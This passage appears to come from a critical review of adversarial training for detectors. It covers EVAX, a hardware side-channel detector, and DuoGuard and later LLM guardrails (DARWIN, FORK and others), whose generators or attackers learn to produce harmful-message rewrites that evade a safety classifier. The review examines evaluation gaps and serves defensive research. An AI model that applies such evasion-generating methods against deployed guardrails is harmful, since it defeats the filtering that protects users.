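Their generator receives random numbers and the name of an attack type, and produces a list of 145 counter values. A discriminator classifies the list as a real or fake example of that type. The researchers designed this setup to produce attack patterns that are hard to distinguish from safe programs. They then add the generated attacks and generated safe examples to the training data for a separate detector. The generator therefore trains against the discriminator, whereas BugLab's generator trains against the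 detector that the developers keep.

Nobody can run a list of counter values to see whether the attack works. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues instead check that pairs of counters rise and fall together much as they do in a real attack of the same type. They consider it an advantage that criminals can't turn the values back into a working program. But because nobody can run them, some generated "attacks" could be patterns that no attack would produce.

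All the tests of EVAX ran on a simulated processor. The attacks were recreations of published ones and about 1.2 million samples from three automated tools, so none had been caught in use. On the attacks from the tools, EVAX had an area under the ROC curve of 0.985, compared with 0.797 for PerSpectron, an earlier detector. EVAX also used more counters (145 against 106), so its generated examples may not explain the whole gain.

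The study has no purely random control, but its automated tools are close to one because they make many variants of known attacks without learning from the detector. A detector trained on their output caught at most 78% of the evasive attacks, whereas EVAX caught 93%.

The researchers also removed one attack type at a time from training and tested the detector on it. EVAX detected 98% of one recent Meltdown-style attack, compared with 38% for PerSpectron. Three other types leaked data before EVAX detected them. When the researchers added examples of those three to the training data, EVAX detected them with at least 99% accuracy. The generator had evidently not produced examples similar enough to them.

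EVAX raised about four false alarms per million instructions on ordinary benchmark programs, which would be thousands every second at around two billion instructions a second. A false alarm only turns on a defence that slows the processor. The paper reports an average slowdown of 3.5% with one such defence, compared with 74% if it were always on. But the defence stays on for a million instructions after each alarm, so evenly spaced false alarms would keep it on nearly all the time. The reported slowdown makes sense only if the false alarms come in clusters or if the simulations used shorter periods.

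### A generator for harmful requests

Companies often place a small safety classifier, or guardrail, in front of a chatbot to flag harmful messages. Most of the labelled examples used to train these classifiers are in English. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned generator that produces more examples in French, German and Spanish. The resulting classifier, DuoGuard, has only 0.5 billion parameters.

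The method starts with about 2.1 million labelled messages, 81% of them in English. A language model rewrites each message eight times in a chosen language, and each rewrite is supposed to remain harmful or harmless like the original. An untrained copy of the same model rates how harmful each rewrite is, and the system discards those whose rating doesn't fit the label. It also discards refusals and rewrites whose length has changed too much. The classifier then trains from scratch on the original messages plus the rewrites it got wrong.

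The generator learns from pairs of versions of the same message. In most pairs, both versions pass the rating check but the classifier gets only one of them wrong, and the generator learns to prefer that one. The generator also rewrites harmless messages, so it can learn to cause false alarms as well as misses. The rating check is weaker than running a test because it relies on a language model to judge what is harmful.

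Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this contest settles into an equilibrium, in which neither side can improve by changing alone. In each round, the ideal generator chooses text $\tilde{x}$ with a probability proportional to

$$G_0(\tilde{x})\; p(y \mid \tilde{x})^{-1/\beta},$$

where $G_0$ is the untrained generator's probability, $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label, and $\beta$ controls how closely the generator must stick to its starting point. Take two texts that were equally likely at first, where the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 10% for one and 90% for the other. The generator will now favor the harder text by nine to one if $\beta$ is 1, but only by about 1.25 to one if $\beta$ is 10.

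The conditions of the convergence proof can hold only if $\beta$ is more than eight times the number of texts that the generator could write, and a $\beta$ that large would keep the generator almost exactly as it started. Training may well converge with a smaller value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee good results on real messages, since the classifier is at its best only for the texts this generator produces.

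The closest thing to a natural test is ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. DuoGuard's F1 score on the English messages was 70.1%, compared with 54.0% for the best of four other guardrails, an 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3. On a German translation, the scores were 61.4% and 48.0%. However, DuoGuard's original training data included ToxicChat's own training messages, except any that overlapped with the test, so the classifier was trained on messages from the same source.

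The other five test sets don't come from a comparable record of chatbot use, and DuoGuard's results on them were mixed. These are the English F1 scores.

| Test set | DuoGuard | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.1% | 72.3% |
| RTP-LX | 91.7% | 54.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| XSTest | 82.3% | 88.8% |
| XSafety | 48.5% | 62.3% |

DuoGuard scored higher on BeaverTails, which had also supplied training data, and on RTP-LX, but lower on the other three. The paper doesn't report false-positive rates. XSTest was designed to catch models that mistake harmless messages for harmful ones, so DuoGuard's lower score there may partly reflect false alarms. However, F1 scores don't distinguish false alarms from misses.

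It is also unclear how much the trained generator contributed. The paper reports large gains in the three other languages after the first round, but in the published procedure, the generator writes the first round's examples before it is trained. Those examples were also 87% non-English, so the gains could come from a better balance of languages alone. The researchers didn't compare DuoGuard with a classifier trained on the same amount of text from an untrained generator. They report the gains only as averages over all six test sets, so we can't tell whether the generator helped with messages from real users.

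Later systems also train a generator against a guardrail. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) trains its generator with group-relative reinforcement learning. *DARWIN* (2026) includes the kind of control that DuoGuard lacks, comparing three training methods with equal training budgets. The guardrail found an average of 95.0% of harmful messages across nine test sets when the adversary adapted to it, 91.7% when the adversary kept changing without that feedback, and 89.6% when the examples were fixed. This suggests that feedback from the guardrail helps, but recall doesn't measure how many harmless messages the guardrail blocked.

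*FORK* (2026) measures the effect on harmless use more directly. It trains an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each, and measures how often attacks succeed and how often ordinary tasks are completed. After two rounds, the attack success rate was on average 64 percentage points lower than with no guardrail, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks without an attacker was unchanged. Later rounds made little overall difference, even though the attacker kept improving against the current guardrail. All of these results come from the 65 pairs of tasks used in training, so they don't show how well the guardrail would handle new requests.

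New kinds of harmful request also appear after a guardrail goes into use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters that its developers updated six times. Each update began when the system confirmed a problem in use, such as a new way of evading the guardrail or a kind of harm it didn't cover. The paper argues that a guardrail can do well on the usual fixed test sets and still fail on threats that emerged later. The guardrail's developers are releasing test sets for six such threats.
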